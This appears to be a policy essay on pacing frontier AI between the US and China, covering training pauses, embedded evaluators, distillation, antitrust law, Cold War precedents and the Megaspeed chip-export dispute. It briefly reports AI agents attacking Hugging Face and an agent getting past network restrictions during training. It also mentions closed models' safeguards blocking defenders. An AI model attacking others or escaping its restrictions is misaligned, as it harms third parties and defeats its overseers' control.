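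Only the last row has a penalty that a company could not escape by changing its mind. That penalty is only proposed, and American law would not bind a Chinese developer. If developers produced two generations of models a year and the wait delayed each by a full three months, the Americans would lose a nine-month lead over China in eighteen months. The actual loss would be smaller, because older models and human researchers could continue the work during the wait.

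Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, but Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond coolly.

### Evaluators with a desk and a badge

The rest of the plan depends most on embedded evaluators, because a company that slows down only if others do has to know whether they have done so. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei's proposal would give evaluators desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive material, but it could not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable.

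A related review shows how hard that last distinction is to enforce. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. In November it reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. He may well be right, but readers can't tell whether a redacted detail is dangerous or just awkward. The review was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began before it.

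Critics also doubt evaluators' access and independence. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a blog post that mostly welcomes the idea, finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because both have intellectual property to hide. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also says that METR, which takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for the regulator, and the bank can't replace them.

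The difficulty is even greater for a Chinese developer, which would be reading a redacted report by an American organisation about an American company. It would trust a team that included Chinese evaluators more, but Anthropic would be extremely reluctant to give those evaluators internal access.

### The training pauses of 2026

In August, OpenAI announced that after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent got past network restrictions during training, and OpenAI paused other training and tool use by its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

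Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments in the summer. In November it went further and postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from that month to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Smaller research projects continued. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from training and related teams to safety and similar work, and was moving more than 100 others.

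Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

These halts show that a frontier developer can stop large training jobs for weeks and stay in business. Anthropic's shares rose about 10% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a six-month pause. The transfers also suggest how a company could stay ready to resume training, since engineers who spend two months on security remain on the payroll.

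The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic are much weaker evidence that rivals would reciprocate. OpenAI stopped because its own systems had misbehaved, and Anthropic stopped to improve its security. Neither made the length of its pause depend on what a competitor did, so rivals had no offer to accept. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Freedom Bunker. Google and Moonshot had not refused to match Anthropic, which announced the full delay only on 30 November. But nobody slowed down in late October, when Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month. Anthropic itself released two new models on 9 November.

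By Kydd's reasoning, outsiders can learn little from Anthropic's pause, because a company determined to win would also stop for six weeks to protect its next model from theft. One critic accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint. Outsiders can't rule this out, but an evaluator who had seen the training plan in October could.

A pause that invited reciprocity would look more like Osgood's GRIT. Anthropic could announce that it would wait 30 days instead of 14 before using its next model for research, and that evaluators would confirm this. It could add that it would wait 60 days the next time if OpenAI and Google had done the same. Otherwise, it would go back to 14 days.

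### Measuring the pace

Developers would also need a measure of progress they all accept. Amodei compares his proposed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, to the SALT agreements of the 1970s. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count the missiles SALT capped.

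In November OpenAI suggested a measure. It published figures on how the perplexity of its models had fallen over the years and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If *p* is the probability the model gives to each word (or part of a word) that actually comes next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it picked at random from eight words. A limit might bar companies from reducing this figure by more than a certain amount in a year.

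Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and companies could publish it without revealing how they train. But scores are comparable only when models are tested on the same text, divided into words the same way, and a company could lower its score by training on the test. Perplexity also describes the model after pretraining, so a developer could make the model far more capable with reinforcement learning or better tools without changing the score.

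### Scientists and companies in China

Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a similar limit long before Amodei proposed his. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings that began in 2023, bring together senior researchers such as Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants set out several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Another ruled out systems that could carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that others could verify.

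Scientists can make such joint statements because the statements aren't binding. They give officials and companies a text that people from both countries have already accepted, which can save months of argument over definitions. But scientists like Yao and Bengio can't order companies like Alibaba or OpenAI to stop a training run.

Chinese companies have also made safety promises. Zhipu signed the commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised through an industry alliance to test their models for dangers, protect their systems and be open about what the models can do. The Chinese text resembles Western commitments but contains no promise to pause. A promise from a Chinese company also means less than one from its government, because Beijing can impose a limit on every developer in the country or quietly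 tell one to ignore its pledge.

Shared testing standards are probably the most practical subject for developers in different countries to discuss directly. A conditional pledge needs a trigger, such as a model helping a novice to make a pathogen, and it works only if both sides would accept the same test result as meeting it. Some testing in China is already independent of the developers. In *AI #197*, thezvi mentions a safety evaluation of DeepSeek by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation.

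Amodei, Altman and Bengio asked governments for shared rules when they addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. Roytburg reported that Altman called for fast, shared incident reports and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. The session placed no binding obligations on developers. No American company and Chinese company have publicly agreed that each will limit its training if the other does.

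Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Council that when his staff tried to defend themselves in July with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them. The staff used an open Chinese model instead. So a company's refusal to deal with Chinese AI can also reduce safety.

### Stolen weights and copied answers

A company that pauses development can lose its lead if a competitor steals its latest model. Slow network links could help inspectors enforce a training limit, and they would also make theft harder. Copying a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second, but more than 11 days at a megabyte a second. Anthropic now requires staff to use restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models.

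Distillation, which copies a model through its answers, is harder to stop. A developer sends a strong model many thousands of questions and trains its own model on the replies. It can get much of the skill at a fraction of the cost, without getting the original weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so the accounts would not have stood out individually. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek.

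The evidence comes largely from the records of the accusers, who compete with the accused. Developers everywhere distil their own models, and American companies trained theirs on a great deal of writing whose authors never agreed to it. Even so, the accusations matter to any talks about pacing. If a Chinese developer can distil each new American model within weeks, a pause in America slows both countries, but American companies will feel they are funding their competitors' research.

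Amodei wants to deal with this before slowing down much. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, stronger protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. This is a company's version of a two-track policy, and Beijing has reacted as the security dilemma predicts. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

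The New Indian Express compares Amodei's essay with a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard rushes to catch up. This outcome can be avoided if the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, which cutting its chip supply does not achieve. On that view, Amodei should have written more than one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. The result is theoretical, and a laggard without chips could hardly rush to catch up, but sharing evidence of accidents would be easy to try.

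### What competition and export law allow

Competing AI developers that agree to slow development may be breaking the law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that American courts could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act can prohibit. A separate law gives joint research only partial protection. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, so such a pact between Anthropic and Moonshot could be illegal in both countries.

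Even the GRIT-style announcement could carry antitrust risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive told investors that the company would stop undercutting its rival if the rival did the same. The commission objected to the invitation itself, although no agreement had followed. A safety pause has a much better purpose than raising coupon prices, but a cautious lawyer would notice the similarity.

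Amodei has asked the government for an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A law that ordered every frontier developer to wait would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute have not made a deal with each other.

Under US export law, an American company may need a licence to explain unpublished technical details to a Chinese engineer, even if they are in the same room. Published research is generally exempt, so the easiest way for developers to share a safety method between the US and China is to publish it. This works well for a method of detecting deception, but not for a test that lists the steps for making a pathogen.

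### China as an excuse, and safety as a weapon

Critics accuse AI companies of invoking China whenever someone proposes to regulate them. The accusation fits Amodei less well than it fits opponents of any slowdown, such as Trump, who answered the September essay with "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei rejects a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead, but he also says America's lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that nobody should trust self-regulation by big technology companies as a complete solution.

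Asking a company what it would do if China also agreed to stop is a good test of its sincerity. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects that he would not. Amodei's other reasons for opposing a pause, that AI will bring enormous benefits and that careful developers can build it safely, would still apply if China signed, so his answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

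Others suspect the companies of using safety to hold back competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic's costs from embedded evaluators become an advantage once the state imposes them on everyone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown. The table of leads partly supports this suspicion, because a pause by all American developers would preserve their current order.

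The companies' best answer is that they have accepted some of the burden themselves. Amodei wants the law to cover only developers at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups. He can also point to Anthropic's sacrifices, including holding back its Mythos models for months. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks circumstances forced some of them. The post also discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much of state AI law. In November Amodei opposed broad federal pre-emption and wanted states to be free to go further in most areas.

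A company can believe in a rule and also profit from it, so the rule's details are better evidence of whether it is fair than the company's motives. A waiting period is harder to dismiss as a trick if it applies equally to the leading developer, if the regulator rather than the company chooses the evaluators, and if open models face the same danger thresholds as closed ones. Chinese developers would also ask for an assurance that Washington won't use their pause to tighten chip controls, which no American company can give them.

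## Why some two-track policies lasted and others collapsed

The United States would have to give any assurance about chip controls, and China would have to believe that Congress and later presidents would honour it. The United States has previously made bargains that it could not fully deliver because of domestic politics. Two of them, with the Soviet Union in the 1970s and with North Korea in the 1990s, ended in a more dangerous rivalry.

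### Soviet-American détente, 1972 to 1980

In Moscow in May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement freezing the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. They also agreed in a statement of Basic Principles that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with good relations.

The two governments had different ideas of what this ruled out. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped that trade and recognition would give Moscow so much to lose that it would hold back in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Soviet leaders thought they could keep the peace with Washington and still support revolutions elsewhere. Brezhnev openly told his party's congress in 1976 that détente did not abolish the laws of class struggle. The Americans also sought advantage. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Kissinger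 worked to push the Soviet Union out of Middle Eastern diplomacy, and he didn't regard this as a breach. Inspections could not have settled the argument, because the two sides disagreed about what they had promised.

The trade deal collapsed first. In October 1972 Nixon's government promised to charge Soviet goods the same tariffs as most other countries' goods, which required a vote in Congress. That summer Moscow had begun charging emigrants, many of them Jews, for their education. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment that withheld normal tariffs and government credits from communist countries that restricted emigration. Kissinger got private Soviet assurances on emigration, but Jackson announced them publicly as a victory, and Moscow denied giving them. Congress passed the amendment anyway and capped new export credits to the Soviet Union at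 $300 million over four years. In January 1975, less than two weeks after Gerald Ford signed the law, Moscow rejected the trade agreement. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, though it rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when Moscow wanted the Senate to approve a new arms treaty.

Later in 1975 the two powers armed opposing sides in Angola's civil war, and Cuba sent tens of thousands of troops to help the Soviet-backed side. Congress, with Vietnam fresh in its memory, cut off American covert aid that winter. Kissinger had lost both the reward he had planned to offer Moscow and one of the few penalties he could impose. In 1977 and 1978 the Soviet Union flew weapons to Ethiopia for its war with Somalia over the Ogaden region, and Cuban troops fought there too. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, later said that the SALT arms control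 talks lay buried in the sands of the Ogaden.

Carter and Brezhnev still signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling later to 2,250. The treaty soon ran into trouble in the Senate, where members wanted higher defence spending and were alarmed by reports of a Soviet brigade in Cuba that had been there for years. On 12 December, the day NATO adopted its Double-Track Decision, the Soviet leadership approved the invasion of Afghanistan. The trade deal had collapsed, the treaty was stalled and new American missiles were on the way, so Soviet leaders may have felt they had little left to lose. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

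The limits on weapons outlasted détente. The United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to SALT II's ceilings until 1986, although the US Senate never voted on the treaty. The treaty limiting missile defences lasted until 2002. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, but they had no agreed way to judge each other's conduct in Africa.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994 to 2003

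In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. Bill Clinton's government prepared to seek UN sanctions and studied plans to bomb the site. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and secured an offer to freeze the nuclear programme. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

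North Korea agreed to shut down the reactor and the plant that extracted plutonium, stop building two larger reactors and let inspectors monitor the freeze. The United States agreed to arrange for two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs to be built, with a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first of them was running. Both countries promised to move towards normal relations.

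Eighteen days later, Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress. Clinton had not submitted it as a treaty, so Congress never voted on it as a whole, but he needed Congress to fund the oil every year. The shipments often arrived late. South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the reactors, and their own disputes with the North delayed the project, first after a North Korean submarine ran aground on the South's coast in 1996 and again after a North Korean rocket flew over Japan in 1998. Washington lifted most of its trade restrictions only in 2000, and workers poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002, when the reactor should have been nearly finished.

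Meanwhile North Korea had obtained equipment for enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb, from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Inspectors at Yongbyon could not have seen this. In October 2002 an American envoy confronted North Korean officials about the programme. Washington said they admitted to it, but they later denied doing so. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

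It is hard to say whether Washington was right to stop the oil. The suspicion that North Korea was enriching uranium had a real basis, since in 2010 it showed American visitors a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. But in 2007 American intelligence officials said they were only moderately confident that the enrichment effort had continued after 2002. The freeze had kept the known plutonium out of weapons for eight years, and the two unfinished reactors, which could have produced enough for dozens of bombs a year, had decayed. Washington could hardly have kept rewarding a government it had caught cheating. Even so, its response to the uranium programme, which probably needed years to produce bomb material, let North Korea restart a plutonium programme that could do so within months.

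### Six cases and five conditions

These two cases suggest five conditions that might help a two-track policy last. The table applies them to both cases and to four from earlier sections. The judgements are rough.

| Case | Limited and shared aim | Detection in time | Pressure tied to a stated offer | Insulation from other quarrels | Consent of allies and legislatures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
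| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Still in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | On paper | No | No | Yes | Yes | In force, but the Soviet Union cheated for years |
| Détente, 1972–80 | Only on missiles | Yes, for missiles | Loosely | No | Not from Congress | Collapsed, though missile limits survived |
| Double-Track Decision, 1979 | Limited, but not shared at first | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, despite protests | Treaty from 1987 to 2019 |
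| Agreed Framework, 1994 | Limited, but only partly shared | Only for plutonium | Yes, but with late deliveries | No | From allies, not from Congress | Collapsed in 2002–03 |
| Iran agreement, 2015 | Limited, but only partly shared | Yes, while inspectors had access | Yes | No | From European allies, not from Congress | United States left in 2018 |

The policies that collapsed lacked both insulation from other disputes and the support of Congress. We can't tell from these cases which mattered more, because legislators who oppose a deal usually point to the rival's behaviour elsewhere. Jackson cited Soviet limits on emigration, and opponents of the Iran agreement cited Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups.

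Other rows are hard to reconcile. The Biological Weapons Convention had almost no means of detecting violations and is still in force, partly because nobody could prove the Soviet ones. The Double-Track Decision led to a treaty even though the two sides shared no aim for most of the period. SALT II's ceilings held for years without the Senate's consent.

Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them. The cases are also famous, so hindsight can affect how they are judged, and someone who knows that détente collapsed will find it easy to call its aims vague. The United States was a central party to all six, which probably makes Congress look more important than legislatures are in general. The conditions therefore can't give odds of success for the AI talks and are best used as questions to ask about them.

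### Robert Putnam's two-level game

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game at two tables. A negotiator bargains with the rival at one table and needs the agreement, at the other, of people at home who can block the deal, such as legislators, ministries, companies or generals. Putnam called the set of deals those people would accept a "win-set". Agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

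Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many data-centre inspections China will allow each year. China's leaders would accept up to 20, and Congress would support a deal with at least 12, so any number from 12 to 20 would work. If Congress insisted on 18, American negotiators could say that they were unable to accept fewer, and might get 18 where they would otherwise have settled for 14. If Congress insisted on 25, there would be no deal. Opposition at home can therefore strengthen a negotiator, but too much of it makes agreement impossible.

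Negotiators may also misjudge where that point is. If the Americans think Congress wants 12 inspections when it wants 22, they will sign a deal for 15 and fail to deliver it. Putnam called this involuntary defection, as distinct from deliberate cheating. The rival may not see the difference. Nixon and Kissinger had intended to give Moscow a tariff deal, but in 1975 it had none. Inspections and penalties can deter a government from cheating on purpose, but they do little when its legislature won't fund a promise or a ministry won't carry it out.

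### How the AI talks measure up

An incident channel is a limited aim, and both governments have some reason to want it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could accommodate, as VOA reported. But on 20 November Trump announced a broader aim, saying that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The two sides might interpret "guardrails" differently, as happened with the Basic Principles of 1972. Americans might take it to mean rules for dangerous models, while Chinese officials might think that partners in safety should not restrict each other's chips. China's ministries already say that the November chip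 rule breaks an understanding between the leaders.

Neither side has agreed to a limit, so there is little yet for either to detect. Washington has not said what China could do to have the chip rule lifted.

The talks are vulnerable to trade disputes. The September summit that created the AI channel also extended the tariff truce and secured a Chinese promise to buy American coal, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). Disputes over chips can strain such a package, as they did an earlier truce. In May 2025, days after the two governments suspended tariffs, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" would violate American export controls. Gan (2025), in *US and China are already feuding again after unexpected trade truce*, reported that Beijing accused Washington of undermining the consensus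 from the tariff talks. Commerce removed the phrase, and Beijing was still not satisfied, but negotiators met again in London the next month and the truce survived.

Bessent said the leaders did not discuss allegations of Chinese spying around Nvidia when they met in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times. The allegations were widely covered in the American press at the time, and two of Trump's cabinet secretaries had been at odds over them.

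### The dispute over Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips (Associated Press, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). At the mid-2025 price of an H100, $4 billion would buy about 129,000 chips, enough for four training runs of the size in the earlier examples. American officials suspect that the company diverted chips to China, but Megaspeed says it obeys export controls.

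The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments gave this chronology in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). But Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, the trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026.

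White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act since the autumn of 2025, according to *Scoop*, a report for Axios (Curi and Caputo, 2026). In a second report that day, also titled *Scoop*, Caputo and Curi (2026) wrote that Trump had approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China". The others answered that China was already doing the things he feared. Trump told them to go ahead, and outside the Oval Office Lutnick offered to draw up options and come back.

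These details come from unnamed officials, most of whom seem to have been on the winning side of the argument. A Commerce spokesperson denied reports that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. But Bessent himself described the central disagreement on television on 13 November, saying that several departments had supported the listing for months but that "Commerce has the pen".

Three days later a reporter asked Trump about the delay, and he said Lutnick "might've delayed it" because otherwise "you could have a blow up with China". Townhall's *Trump Isn't Considering Swapping Out This Cabinet Secretary* (2026) gives the fullest version of his remarks, in which he also said he understood both sides and would make a decision. Trump had reportedly approved the crackdown three times, but he was now defending the official accused of blocking it. Lower-level officials could reasonably have wondered which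 instruction to follow.

The delay may have had reasons other than fear of a quarrel with China. Caputo and Curi report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling China weaker chips would keep it dependent on American technology. The New York Times reported that a Commerce official had stopped an inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. A person familiar with the inquiry denied this to the Associated Press. Prosecutors may also have wanted time to build their case.

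The delay also affected many other companies. Commerce added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and Megaspeed's listing, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* reports that the administration had held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. The gap began around the time of the 2025 trade truce, about seven months before Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks. If diplomacy caused the gap, it was mostly diplomacy over tariffs and rare earths.

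It is unclear how much the delay mattered. If Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, an earlier listing would have blocked few direct sales, although it could have warned off resellers. McGuire argues that even the November listing does little, because Commerce left out a designation that extends the blacklist to more foreign-made goods, and most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that officials will now refuse Megaspeed a licence by default. If that is right, the missing designation matters mainly for weaker chips.

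### Congress takes some of the choices away

Legislators in both parties reacted to the Nvidia scandal by pushing three bills, which the Senate had already put in its version of the annual defence act:

- the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres;
- the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or monitoring stocks;
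- the Match Act would have Washington negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then apply American controls abroad.

On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed to go into the final defence package. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress has passed the defence act every year for half a century. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure. This time the administration had given technical advice without endorsing the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It had also added the language on foreign data centres to the AI Overwatch Act.

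In Putnam's terms, Congress is narrowing the American win-set. That could help Bessent, who can tell Chinese negotiators that legislators would be tougher than he is. But it also makes it harder to offer chips in a deal, because a president can withdraw a rule much more easily than a law. This may matter little for the next 18 months, since Trump already opposes selling Blackwells to China. But the restriction could outlive its purpose. Congress did not free Russia from the Jackson-Vanik amendment until 2012, more than twenty years after the Soviet Union collapsed and its citizens became free to leave. A law on AI chips could avoid this by stating what China would have to do for the president to lift the controls.

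A former congressman who opposes the bills recalls that after he voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, foreign manufacturers began advertising satellites without American parts. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he warns that the same could happen with chips, noting that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Some of that growth must be due to China's own limits on buying Nvidia chips rather than to American controls.

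### Constraints in Beijing and among allies

Xi also has people at home to satisfy, though he doesn't have to win a vote in Congress. In April 2025 he called for "self-reliance" in AI and promised to use the state's resources to overcome China's weakness in advanced chips. A deal that exchanged inspections for American chips would conflict with that policy and take customers from Huawei. The military and security services would also have to let foreigners near computers that those services may be using. Outsiders can read Congress's bills but can only guess how these groups argue with Xi. American negotiators are therefore more likely to misjudge China's win-set than Chinese negotiators are to misjudge America's.

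Chinese commentators follow Washington's divisions closely. Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed the November rule on "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. This explanation may help Xi keep talking, because he can treat a restriction as the work of Trump's subordinates. It would be less convincing if Trump signed the restrictions into law.

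Allies and partners have had less say than in 1979, when the governments due to host NATO's new missiles took part in the decision. The chip rule listed Thailand, an American treaty ally, as a place with a high risk of diversion in the same week that Trump signed a trade agreement with Thailand in Manila. Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers bound for Malaysia. ETV Bharat reported that Malaysia was checking whether companies had re-exported chips, and that it said it would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. These governments seem willing to help against smuggling, but they also want the data centres. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, days after his government had exempted American-owned sites in those countries from the new licences.

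The Match Act would also put strain on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies ASML and Tokyo Electron make equipment for chip factories. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. Lawmakers have softened the bill to let such companies service restricted machines with American permission, instead of banning this outright. But if the Dutch or Japanese government thought Washington might bargain the restrictions away in talks with Beijing, it would have little reason to accept the losses.

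### Two readings of November 2026

The president's own words support the view that talks are eroding American vigilance. His government put nobody on the blacklist for 13 months, and he accepted that fear of a "blow up" might explain the delay over Megaspeed. Meanwhile, Commerce approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records cited in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Most of those chips may never have reached the mainland, but that was largely Beijing's choice. The crackdown came only after two events, without which Megaspeed might still be off the list. One was a scandal about Huang's alleged affair with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. The other was an election that Trump's party lost.

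On the other reading, the two tracks survived considerable stress. The US Commerce Department issued the chip rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and Xi still met him three days later. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for a return to "consultation and cooperation", Global Times reported. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed four days after the meeting, and a day later China extended its pause on the minerals ban. The trade war Lutnick predicted had not begun by early December.

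Both readings fit the sequence of events. The trade truce probably made Washington slower to enforce its rules for a year. When Washington did act, China tolerated more than the cautious officials had expected. That makes their caution look excessive, though Beijing may only be waiting for the deadlines in January and February. There is little sign that anyone delayed a listing to protect the AI dialogue itself.

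Later decisions about the other companies will be better evidence. The seven firms Commerce listed in November came from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and all had links to Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). DeepSeek and CXMT were not among them. If officials still consider those two a threat but leave them off the list to secure another extension of the truce, the first reading will be much harder to dismiss.
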